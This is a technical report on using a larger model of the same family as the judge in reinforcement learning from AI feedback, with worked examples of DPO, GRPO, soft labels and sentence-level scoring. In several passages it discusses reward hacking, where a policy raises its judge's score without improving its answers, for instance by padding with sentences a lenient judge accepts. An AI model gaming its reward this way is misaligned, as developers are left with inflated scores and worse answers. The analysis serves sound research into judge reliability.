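# Using a Larger Model of the Same Family as the Judge in Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback

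## What an AI judge does and what counts as the same family

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on ratings from another language model. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people supply the ratings. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that rates its answers is called the judge. Often both come from the same developer and differ only in size or version, so a small model learns from a larger model's ratings. This is cheap and convenient, but the judge may rate text that resembles its own more highly, and the policy may then learn to produce similar text instead of better answers.

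### From human ratings to AI ratings

A policy might produce two answers to the prompt "How long does sunlight take to reach the Earth?" Answer A reads "About eight minutes and twenty seconds." Answer B reads "Sunlight arrives instantly, since nothing is faster than light, which is why we always see the Sun exactly as it is now." A rater who marks A as better creates a preference pair, which records the prompt, both answers and which one the rater preferred, but not the reason for the preference.

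*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from that model, ask people to pick the better one in each pair, and use the picks to train a reward model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the model being trained, to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty is needed partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

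RLAIF uses an AI model instead of a person to pick the better of two responses, and can leave the rest of the training process unchanged. It originated in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a project of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional AI* kept human raters for helpfulness (135,296 comparisons) but used a language model to judge harmlessness (182,831 comparisons). For each pair, the model received a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, the two responses and one written principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Under one principle, the model had to pick the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

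The label was the probability that the model assigned to each option, so a pair could be labeled 70 to 30 instead of as a complete win for one option. Bai and colleagues found that these soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When they had the model reason in writing before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent, and they got better results by limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent.

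*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) made a like-for-like comparison of AI and human labels, which Bai and colleagues had not done. The study trained policies from the Extra-Small version (XS) of Google's PaLM 2, some on human labels and some on labels from the Large version. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, against 73% for the policy trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. On a test of harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of the responses from the policy trained on AI labels harmless, against 76% for the one trained on human labels.

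This is fairly good evidence that a larger model from the same family can serve as the judge, since people did the final scoring. But the experiment had no unrelated judge of similar ability, so it doesn't show whether having the judge and policy come from the same family helped, hurt or made no difference.

### Reward models, DPO and GRPO

A judge's verdicts can reach the policy by several routes. The oldest uses a reward model, typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that the rater would prefer one answer to the other. If answers A and B about sunlight get equal scores, the reward model predicts that the rater is equally likely to prefer either. Once trained, it can score answers that the judge never saw. Lee and colleagues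 point out that fitting a reward model to AI labels is a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behaviour into another. The reward model can therefore pick up any of the judge's systematic preferences, good or bad.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. It minimizes this loss:

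$$\text{Loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log r_w - \log r_l)\big)\big]$$

The letter *w* marks the preferred answer and *l* the other one. Each *r* is the probability that the policy now gives to its answer, divided by the probability that a frozen reference model gives to the same answer. The reference is usually a copy of the policy from before this training, so *r* measures how much more probable the answer has become since then. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, β sets how closely the policy must stay to the reference, and 𝔼 is an average over all pairs.

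At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for every pair is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has made answer A 7.4 times as probable as it was at the start and answer B a twentieth as probable, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.47.

Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO gives a pair more weight in the update when the policy's own implied scores rank the two answers contrary to the label. DPO therefore has no built-in protection against a mistaken judge. If the judge marks B as the better answer about sunlight and the policy already favours A, that pair gets more weight than one on which the judge and policy agree.

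Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses scores instead of pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced it as a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well the policy would do on a prompt. GRPO has the policy answer the same prompt several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Murphy (2025), in the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning*, gives eight as a common group size and adds that the algorithm also divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. If a judge gives four attempts 8, 6, 6 and 4 points, the average is 6. The first attempt becomes more probable, the last becomes less probable, and the middle two have no direct effect. The rewards may come from a reward model, directly from a judge, or from a program that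 checks answers against a key.

### Counting a judge's errors

Where a trusted verdict exists, from people or from an answer key, it can serve as a gold label against which to check the judge. Two rates describe the result when the judge accepts or rejects answers one at a time. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose that a judge sees 100 answers, of which 60 are correct:

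| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The true-positive rate is 54 out of 60, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Neither rate is very informative alone, since both would be 100% for a judge that accepted everything.

How clean the training data will be depends on how often the policy is right, as well as on the judge's two rates. In the table, 10 of the 64 accepted answers are wrong, about one in six. If a weaker policy gave only 20 correct answers in 100, the same judge would accept 18 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted answers would be wrong. Small policies are roughly this inaccurate on hard prompts.

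### Degrees of relatedness

The closest relation is a shared checkpoint, where the same weights serve as the judge and as the policy's starting point. Lee and colleagues tried this on helpful dialogue, using PaLM 2 XS as both the judge and the initial policy. People preferred the trained policy to the initial one 66% of the time. The judge and policy are identical only until the first update, because training changes the policy while the judge stays frozen.

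A larger model of the same family comes from the same generation as the policy but has more parameters, as PaLM 2 Large does compared with PaLM 2 XS. The extra size may matter less than expected. When Lee and colleagues replaced the Large judge on summarization with one the same size as the policy, the win rate over the baseline fell from 71% to 68%.

A later version is a newer release in the same line. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) group different sizes and versions together in *Preference Leakage*, a study of judges that favour models trained on the output of a related model. They reason that models in a family typically share an architecture and much of their pretraining data, which should give them similar preferences. This is plausible for models in a family that are released together, but less certain across versions, since a developer can change the data, the architecture or both between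 releases.

Finally, one model may have been trained on another's outputs. Li and colleagues call this inheritance, a term that also covers the case where one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. The two models can come from different companies. In their experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral, on answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The resulting model shares no weights with GPT-4o but may well share some of its patterns of wording and layout.

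In this report, a judge is in the same family as the policy if it is a larger or later model with the same family name. A judge that starts from the same weights as the policy is the extreme case of self-judging, and results about it may not hold for larger or later models. A model from another family does not count, even if it was trained on the judge's outputs. The definition uses names because developers publish them. Training data would be a better guide to how similar two models are, but most developers do not disclose it.

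### Why developers choose a judge from the same family

The usual argument for AI judges is cost. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more, and an AI label less than a cent. Lee and colleagues give a more cautious estimate, that AI labelling is over ten times cheaper. These savings apply to any AI judge, whether or not it belongs to the same family. Developers often choose one from the same family because they can run its weights on their own machines, without paying an outside company for each verdict. For example, in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a Qwen3.5-9B model for dementia care with a frozen Qwen3.5-397B-A17B judge on their own cluster.

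A developer may be unable to use some models as judges because it has no access to them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company offers no commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A developer in China that wants a strong judge has to use a model it can download, a model from another provider or one of its own.

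Licence terms further limit the choice of judge. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement forbids customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with the company's products, apart from a "Permitted Exception". A judge's verdict is also output, so on a plain reading the clause covers judging as well as copying answers. Anthropic takes a similar view of its own terms. It accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of breaching them with a campaign of more than 150,000 exchanges, some of which used Claude to grade answers against rubrics, making it "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Developers avoid such disputes when they use one of their own models as the judge.

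This issue rarely arises for the largest developers, because they already own a strong model. Anthropic notes in the same statement that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller and cheaper versions. Both of the early RLAIF projects also used their own company's models, Anthropic's for Bai and colleagues and Google's for Lee and colleagues. Lambert mentions a technical reason to use models from the same family. In one popular kind of distillation, the large model supplies a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the small one produces, which requires both models to split text into the same tokens. A judge that only returns a verdict does not need this match, but a developer who has set up a family of models for distillation already has a larger model to use as the judge.

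Developers pick a same-family judge because they can afford it, run it and use it lawfully. These reasons are unrelated to whether it scores outputs from its own family accurately and without bias.

### Self-preference, family preference and other biases

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates about RLAIF, that AI preference data is less noisy than human preference data but more biased. This matters for training because random errors tend to cancel out over many thousands of pairs, but bias does not.

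A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers more than their quality justifies. It shows family preference when it does the same for answers from other models in its family. Both definitions account for quality because a strong model that picks its own answer over a weak model's may be right. A raw count of how often a judge picks its own answers is therefore not enough to separate favouritism from merit.

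Two other biases can look similar in the data. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues found it especially in smaller judges, and countered it by asking about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaging the results. Length bias is a tendency to favour the longer answer regardless of its content, so it would help answer B about sunlight no matter which model wrote it.

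Most studies of self-preference and family preference give a judge answers from different developers' models and test whether it favours those from its own model or family. In training, the judge usually compares two answers from the same policy, as with the pair about sunlight, so it cannot favour one because of which model wrote it. It can still favour whichever answer reads more like its own writing. These studies therefore do not measure the bias in a training set.

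## Turning verdicts on whole answers into training data

To turn a judge's verdicts into training data, developers sample several answers to each prompt, show them to the judge, read a number from its output and use that number to build a training signal. Projects differ at every step, for example in whether the judge compares answers from one model or several.

### Sampling answers and prompting the judge

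The answers usually come from the policy, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of Japanese models, sampled four answers to each prompt. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that at least one is good, but it also means more work for the judge.

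A developer can also deliberately try to create a difference in quality between answers. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Cantonese versions of two Qwen3 models. They generated half of the answers with an extra instruction to be extremely detailed, expecting those to be better. But for the smaller model, the judge scored the plain answer higher on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one higher on 19.9%. The team therefore ranked answers by the judge's scores and ignored which instruction had produced them.

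Some pairs include an answer from a model other than the policy. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) paired each answer from the policy with one from a stronger model, because this gave better results than pairing two answers from the policy. The judge then compares answers from different models, so a preference for its own family's answers could directly decide the label.

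Lee and colleagues gave their judge instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=" to complete. On summarization, the judge's verdicts agreed with people's 76.1% of the time when it had a one-line instruction. Agreement rose to 78.0% when the prompt defined a good summary in detail and asked for written reasoning before the verdict. Without the reasoning, adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

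### Reading a comparison as a soft label

A soft label comes from the probabilities behind the judge's choice between "1" and "2". Lee and colleagues took the log-probabilities of the two tokens and applied a softmax, which rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the judge gives the tokens probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of the label that goes to the first answer is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2}$$

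Suppose the developer shows the judge the two answers about sunlight, with A first. The judge gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, which leaves 0.10 for all other tokens. Answer A's share is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.8. The developer reverses the order, and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.36 and "2" a probability of 0.54. Answer A is now second, so its share is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.6. Averaging the two shares, so that neither answer keeps an advantage from its position, gives 0.7, or a soft label of 70 to 30 in favour of A.

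Averaging a judge's verdicts over both answer orders cannot recover a preference hidden by position bias. If a judge gives a share of 0.9 to whichever answer comes first, answer A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, so the averaged label is 50 to 50. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 Large chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, while PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so for 56%. With a small judge, averaging therefore turns many verdicts into near-ties.

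### Reading a rating as an expected score

A judge can also rate one answer at a time. Lee and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10, took the probability of each of the ten possible scores and calculated the expected score:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

The table below compares answer A with a third answer, C, which reads "About eight minutes."

| | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Expected score |
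|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8.3 |
| Answer C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 7.3 |

The most likely score is 8 in both rows, so a developer who recorded only that score would see a tie, but the expected scores differ by a full point. Lee and colleagues finally rescaled the expected score to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, A gets about 0.62 and C gets 0.40.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the average of the judge's distribution with its most likely verdict, using pairs for which people had already picked the better answer. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Ties were a large part of the problem with single verdicts. When GPT-4o rated single answers from 1 to 9, its most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the right answer in 72%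 of those ties. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller judge, tied on 35% of pairs. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that soft scores usually beat single verdicts, but the best range of scores varied with the judge and the dataset, so a developer cannot assume that a scale of 1 to 10 suits every judge.

Whether the judge should reason first depends on the type of verdict. Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning narrows the distribution of scores, because the judge commits to one line of argument before it gives a number. When the judge gave scores and the researchers averaged them, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. When the judge only had to name the better of two answers, reasoning usually helped, which fits the gain Lee and colleagues saw on summarization.

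### Three uses of the verdict

The first use is to train a reward model. With a soft label of 70 to 30, the loss for the pair is

$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log (1 - p)$$

where *p* is the reward model's predicted probability that A is better. The loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 between the two scores. A hard label would leave only the term −log *p*, which keeps falling as the gap grows, so training would push the scores apart however unsure the judge had been.

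The judge labels each pair only once, before reinforcement learning starts, so using a very large one is practical. But the reward model is an imperfect copy of the judge, and it can go out of date as the policy's writing changes. On summarization, Lee and colleagues' reward model agreed with people on 74.2% of pairs when trained on AI labels, compared with 79.3% when trained on human labels.

The second use is to select pairs for DPO. Suppose four answers to a prompt have expected scores of 8.3, 7.3, 7.1 and 3.3. A developer can pair the first with the last and discard the other two. Yu and colleagues did something similar without scores. They had the judge compare 16 answers in a knockout tournament and kept the two best and the two worst.

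Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored answers gives a clear contrast, but it also selects for the judge's errors. The top answer's score is likely to be too high, especially when there are many attempts to choose from. Developers can require a minimum gap in score, which removes many pairs separated only by small random errors. This does not remove a consistent bias, because a bias toward a certain style widens the gap between answers in that style and the rest.

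The third use is to reward the policy directly. GRPO would use all four of the attempts above, and there is no reward model to go out of date. But the judge has to score every answer throughout training, which is why Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge in this experiment.

People preferred Lee and colleagues' directly rewarded summarization policy to the baseline 74% of the time, against 68% for a policy trained through a reward model with a judge of the same size. Between the two policies, people chose the directly rewarded one 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. The researchers attribute the improvement to removing the reward model. But the direct method also used ratings instead of comparisons, so the experiment does not show which change helped. Both methods risk reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving its answers.

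### The LLM-jp-4 recipe

LLM-jp-4 is a good example of current practice because its team published the selection rules. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from a different family than the policies. The team used only models with open-source licences to build its training data, which ruled out Claude, Llama and OpenAI's proprietary models.

The judge gave most answers a whole-number score for helpfulness, and answers to safety prompts a score for safety. The highest-scoring of the four answers became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, subject to these conditions:

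| | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| Best score must be above | 6 | 3 |
| Minimum gap between best and worst | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum ratio of answer lengths | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Four answers with helpfulness scores of 9, 7, 7 and 4 yield one pair, the 9 against the 4. Scores of 8, 8, 8 and 7 yield none because the gap is too small, and scores of 6, 4, 3 and 2 yield none because even the best answer is too weak. The rules therefore tend to select prompts that the policy answers well on some attempts and badly on others. The length rule would also remove the pair from the first example if the answer scoring 9 had 300 tokens and the one scoring 4 had 180. This rule limits length bias but does not eliminate it, since a judge could still favour an answer that is 40% longer.

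The process left 154,561 pairs for the 8B-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32B-parameter model. The team then ran DPO with β = 0.5, which keeps the policy fairly close to its starting point.

The judge, gpt-oss-120b, was less independent of the policies than its family name suggests. Before DPO, the team had fine-tuned both policies on example answers, most of which the judge had written. The judge had also graded those examples on five criteria, and the team kept only the ones with full marks. The policies had therefore learned to imitate the judge before it scored them, which Li and colleagues call inheritance. The team evaluated the finished models but not the versions from just before DPO, so the evaluation does not show how much the verdicts added.

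CantoneseLLM v2 shows how much harm a selection rule can do. Its judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, also came from a different family than the policies. Cheng and colleagues combined the judge's scores with measures of language and length, and required the preferred answer to be longer than the rejected one. Their benchmark included an instruction to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The share of replies that did so fell from 99% to 70% during fine-tuning, then to 10% after DPO. Cheng and colleagues blame their selection rule, which rewarded length and gave no credit for following instructions.

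### PaLM 2 judges and PaLM 2 policies

Lee and colleagues first published the main experiments with a same-family judge in 2023. AI and human labels gave win rates over the baseline of 63% and 64% on helpful dialogue, and 71% and 73% on summarization. But the trained policies wrote longer summaries, about 160 characters against 132 for the baseline. Adjusting for length reduced the summarization win rates to 59% and 61%. AI labels still did about as well as human ones, but most of the apparent improvement over the baseline was gone.

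Larger judges agreed with people more often. On summarization, agreement was 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, 73.8% for Small and 62.7% for Extra-Small. Earlier research estimated that people agree with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs of summaries, so the Large judge looks as reliable as a person. That comparison somewhat overstates the judge's reliability, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs for which people had expressed a confident preference.

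The large difference in agreement had little effect on the trained policies. Using a judge the same size as the policy lowered the win rate by three points, but the drop was not statistically significant, and after the adjustment for length both rates were 59%. Soft labels may explain this. The agreement figure counts a label of 51 to 49 as either right or wrong, but such a label hardly affects a reward model. If many of the small judge's mistakes were near-ties, they would do little harm.

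Agreement is still relevant. Lee and colleagues also trained two policies on labels from the Large judge under different prompts, with agreement rates of 76.1% and 78.0%. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on the higher-agreement labels 59% of the time. With so few policies, it is hard to say how much a given gain in agreement improves a policy.

These experiments are weaker evidence about family preference than they first appear. To train the reward models, the PaLM 2 judges labelled pairs from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had published before PaLM 2 existed, so the judges were not comparing answers by their own family. A PaLM 2 judge scored a PaLM 2 policy's answers only in the experiments with direct rewards. One of these, the experiment with a shared checkpoint, shows that a policy can improve somewhat without a stronger judge, at least when it starts from a modest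 level.

### When feedback adds something to imitation

Sharma and colleagues question whether AI feedback is worth the effort. A developer with a strong judge could instead fine-tune the policy on answers written by that judge. Many projects had fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and then collected feedback from the stronger GPT-4, so the feedback may only have made up for weak examples.

To test this, Sharma and colleagues trained several base models on the same set of prompts. Feedback from GPT-4 improved most of them substantially over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone worked as well as or better than training with the feedback for every base model, and the results with Claude were similar. When the stronger model supplied both the initial examples and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The test should have favoured feedback, since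 the model that labelled the training pairs also graded the final models, under the same instructions. But no humans graded the answers, so the test measures what GPT-4 and Claude prefer.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 answers ranked by quality. The strong model's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. Imitating the strong model moves the policy towards the 80th percentile. Feedback on the policy's own answers can only reinforce the best of them, and few reach that level. Feedback could do better than imitation if the policy already produced some answers above the 80th percentile and the judge labelled them accurately.

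The objection is especially strong for same-family judges, because a developer that owns the larger model is free to train on its answers. Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with doing so. Their summarization baseline had learned from summaries by Reddit users, and people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to those summaries 79% of the time. Imitating PaLM 2 Large might have worked just as well. But weak examples cannot explain the result when the judge and the policy shared a checkpoint, because there was no stronger model to imitate.

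More recent studies do not test a larger model of the same family as the judge, but they help show when feedback is useful. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs in which both answers came from weaker models. Imitating the better answer in each pair lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. In another experiment, training the model with DPO to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama model raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, while imitating its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gains are small, but they show that a model can learn something from the contrast between two answers that it could not learn from either answer alone.

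Developers can sometimes create that contrast without a judge. Geng and colleagues also took the training recipe of Tülu 3, a strong open model, and removed the GPT-4o judge, which had cost about $10,000. Instead, they assumed that a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters writes better answers than one with 1.5 billion. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks. This result is stronger evidence for DPO than for AI judges, and a developer with a family of models could try ranking answers by model size before using a judge.

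Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the quality of the verdicts matters. They trained one of their company's models on pairs labelled either by GPT-4o or by a judge they had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B. The model's score on AlignBench, a Chinese chat benchmark, rose from 7.20 to 7.40 with GPT-4o's labels and to 7.60 with the fine-tuned judge's labels. GPT-4o graded the answers, so any bias towards its own judgements should have favoured the model trained on its labels. The study did not test imitation as an alternative.

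Feedback can also repair a fault caused by imitation. In CantoneseLLM v2, a quarter of the smaller model's fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, and the model then left its reasoning section empty in 64.5% of sampled answers. DPO on judged pairs raised its benchmark average from 48.99 to 59.18, recovering about half of what it had lost in fine-tuning. The larger model, which left the section empty less often, gained only about two points. Cheng and colleagues had no open-weight model fluent in colloquial Cantonese for their models to imitate, but their models sometimes reasoned properly, so the judge could select good attempts.

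Such gains depend on reliable labels. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), DPO with accurate feedback worked especially well when the policy could move far from its starting point. When the feedback was unreliable, DPO helped only within a narrow range of settings, because a policy that could move that far also learned the errors in the labels.

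## Scoring an answer sentence by sentence

A long answer usually mixes true and false sentences, and a single score for the whole answer does not show which are which. Developers can have the judge check one sentence at a time and combine the verdicts into a score. Checking a sentence is easier than grading a page, so even a less capable judge may do it well. But the score depends on the rule for combining verdicts and on how often the judge accepts a false sentence.

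### Splitting the answer and checking each part

Suppose the policy answers the question about sunlight in three sentences: "Sunlight takes about eight minutes and twenty seconds to reach the Earth. It travels about 150 million kilometres on the way. The trip takes slightly longer in January, when the Earth is farthest from the Sun." The last sentence is false, because the Earth is closest to the Sun in January.

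The developer first splits the answer into sentences. Splitting at every full stop works here, but *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) points out that full stops also appear in decimals and computer code, and uses a trained segmentation model instead.

A single sentence can also contain several claims. Answer B about sunlight ("Sunlight arrives instantly, since nothing is faster than light...") combines a true claim with false ones, so neither "correct" nor "incorrect" describes it well. Some projects therefore have a language model break the answer into claims that each state one fact. This step adds noise. When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran one such tool, VeriScore, twice on the same answers in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

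The judge then receives the prompt, the text so far and the sentence to check. The preceding text shows what "it" refers to in a sentence such as "It travels about 150 million kilometres". Alternatively, each claim can be rewritten to stand alone. The judge answers yes or no, and the developer compares the probabilities of the two words. If "yes" gets 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30 for the three sentences and "no" gets the rest, the judge accepts the first two and rejects the third.

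The developer repeats this for several answers to the same prompt and combines each answer's verdicts into one score. As with whole-answer scores, the developer can then pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one or use the scores as rewards.

### Adding, averaging and counting failures

A developer can combine the verdicts in three simple ways: count the accepted sentences, take the share of sentences accepted, or subtract a point for each rejected sentence. The table applies all three to answers of different lengths, assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

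| | Sentences | Wrong | Accepted | Share accepted | Minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 20 | 2 | 18 | 90% | −2 |
| Short answer | 5 | 1 | 4 | 80% | −1 |
| One-sentence answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

Adding the sentence scores ranks the long answer first, and the policy can raise its score by writing more. Counting failures reverses the order, but it gives no credit for content, so an empty answer would get the best possible score. Averaging ranks the one-sentence answer first and the long one second. It doesn't directly reward longer or shorter answers, but a policy can still reach 100% by stating one safe fact and stopping.

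When two answers have the same number of sentences, all three rules rank them the same way. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem by pairing answers of similar length.

A reward model can also score a sentence by how much it changes the score of the text so far. Suppose the score starts at 0 and is 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2 after the first, second and third sentences. The sentence scores are then 0.4, 0.3 and −0.5. Adding them with equal weights gives 0.2, which is just the score of the complete answer. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* therefore uses a model that learns a weight for each sentence. The model trained on preferences between whole answers and beat a conventional reward model by 2.7% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers.

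### How the judge's errors shrink the gap

Consider two ten-sentence answers, one with a single wrong sentence and the other with three. A perfect judge accepts nine sentences of the first and seven of the second, a gap of 2. Now suppose that the judge has a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.40. The expected numbers of accepted sentences are

$$9 \times 0.95 + 1 \times 0.40 = 8.95$$

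$$7 \times 0.95 + 3 \times 0.40 = 7.85$$

The gap is now 1.1. With a false-positive rate of 0.70, the expected numbers are 9.25 and 8.75, and the gap is only 0.5.

The general rule follows from the same sum. Let an answer have *n* sentences, *w* of them wrong, and let *t* and *f* be the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. The expected number of accepted sentences is

$$(n - w)\,t + w f = n t - w\,(t - f)$$

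For two answers of equal length with $w_1$ and $w_2$ wrong sentences, the term *nt* cancels and the expected gap is

$$(w_2 - w_1)(t - f)$$

The true gap is multiplied by *t* − *f*, which is 0.55 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. If the two rates are equal, the gap disappears. If the judge accepts wrong sentences more often than correct ones, the gap changes sign and the worse answer tends to score higher.

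A smaller gap does harm mainly because the random variation in the verdicts does not shrink with it. The size of the gap matters little by itself, since DPO uses only the order of the two answers and GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. If the judge's errors on different sentences are independent, the better answer in the example scores higher 68% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.40, ties 21% of the time, and scores lower 11% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.70, it scores higher only about half the time and lower 20% of the time.

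Real errors are probably not independent. A judge that has learned a false claim is likely to accept every sentence that relies on it, each time the policy repeats the mistake.

When answers differ in length, the judge's errors affect each scoring rule differently. The expected share of accepted sentences is *t* − (*w*/*n*)(*t* − *f*), which depends on length only through the share of wrong sentences, *w*/*n*. The expected number of rejected sentences is *n*(1 − *t*) + *w*(*t* − *f*), which grows with length even if every sentence is true. If *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.40, an answer with 20 true sentences gets one rejection on average, while a five-sentence answer with one false sentence gets 0.8. Counting rejections therefore tends to favour the answer with the false sentence.

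Some developers give +1 for each sentence the judge accepts and −1 for each one it rejects. If the judge's false-positive rate is *f*, a false sentence earns 2*f* − 1 on average, which is −0.2 when *f* is 0.40 and +0.4 when *f* is 0.70. At 0.70, the policy would increase its reward by adding false sentences.

### From human raters to a larger LLaVA model

Researchers first tried this kind of scoring with human raters. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked raters to mark irrelevant or repetitive text and false or unverifiable facts in answers to questions that came with reference passages. The raters also noted whether each answer left out information. This took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers, and the raters agreed with one another more often than they did when comparing whole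 answers.

The team trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The model for factual errors gave +1 or −1 at the end of every sentence, so the policy received feedback at several points in an answer instead of one score at the end. This reward model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. A reward model trained on whole-answer preferences picked the answer that people preferred in only 57.2% of pairs, not much better than chance.

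The policy trained on the separate rewards made fewer factual errors than one trained on people's preferences between whole answers. People also judged its answers better overall in 30.5% of comparisons and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. That advantage is small, but the other policy had trained directly on this kind of overall judgment.

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human raters with a larger model. The policy was LLaVA 1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images, and the judge was LLaVA-NeXT 34B, a later model with the same family name. The two are less closely related than their names suggest, because the judge's language component is a version of Yi-34B, while the policy's derives from Llama.

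The team sampled several answers to each prompt with the same settings, so that the answers would differ in content more than in style. A language model split each answer into factual claims, left out opinions and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question. For example, "The clock reads around 11:20" became "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The judge received the image and the question, but not the rest of the answer. It rejected a claim if "no" was more probable than "yes", and the answer's score was minus the number of rejected claims.

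Yu, Zhang and colleagues kept at most two pairs per prompt. They also dropped pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, until the average difference in length was less than one word. They then trained the policy with DPO in four rounds, each with fresh answers to 4,000 prompts.

On Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions, the share of the policy's descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. On another test, which people graded, the share of answers with invented content fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. The judge's rates were 12.6% and 53.4%, so the policy did better than its judge on both tests, which it probably would not have done by imitating the judge's answers.

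A separate experiment compared scoring by claim with asking the judge for one overall score:

| | Pairs whose order people accepted | Descriptions with invented objects after training |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Scoring by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |

The first column makes both methods look better than they are, because people could also accept a pair if they thought the answers equally good. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30 pairs. The second column is stronger evidence. Training on scores by claim removed more than half of the errors, while training on overall scores removed almost none.

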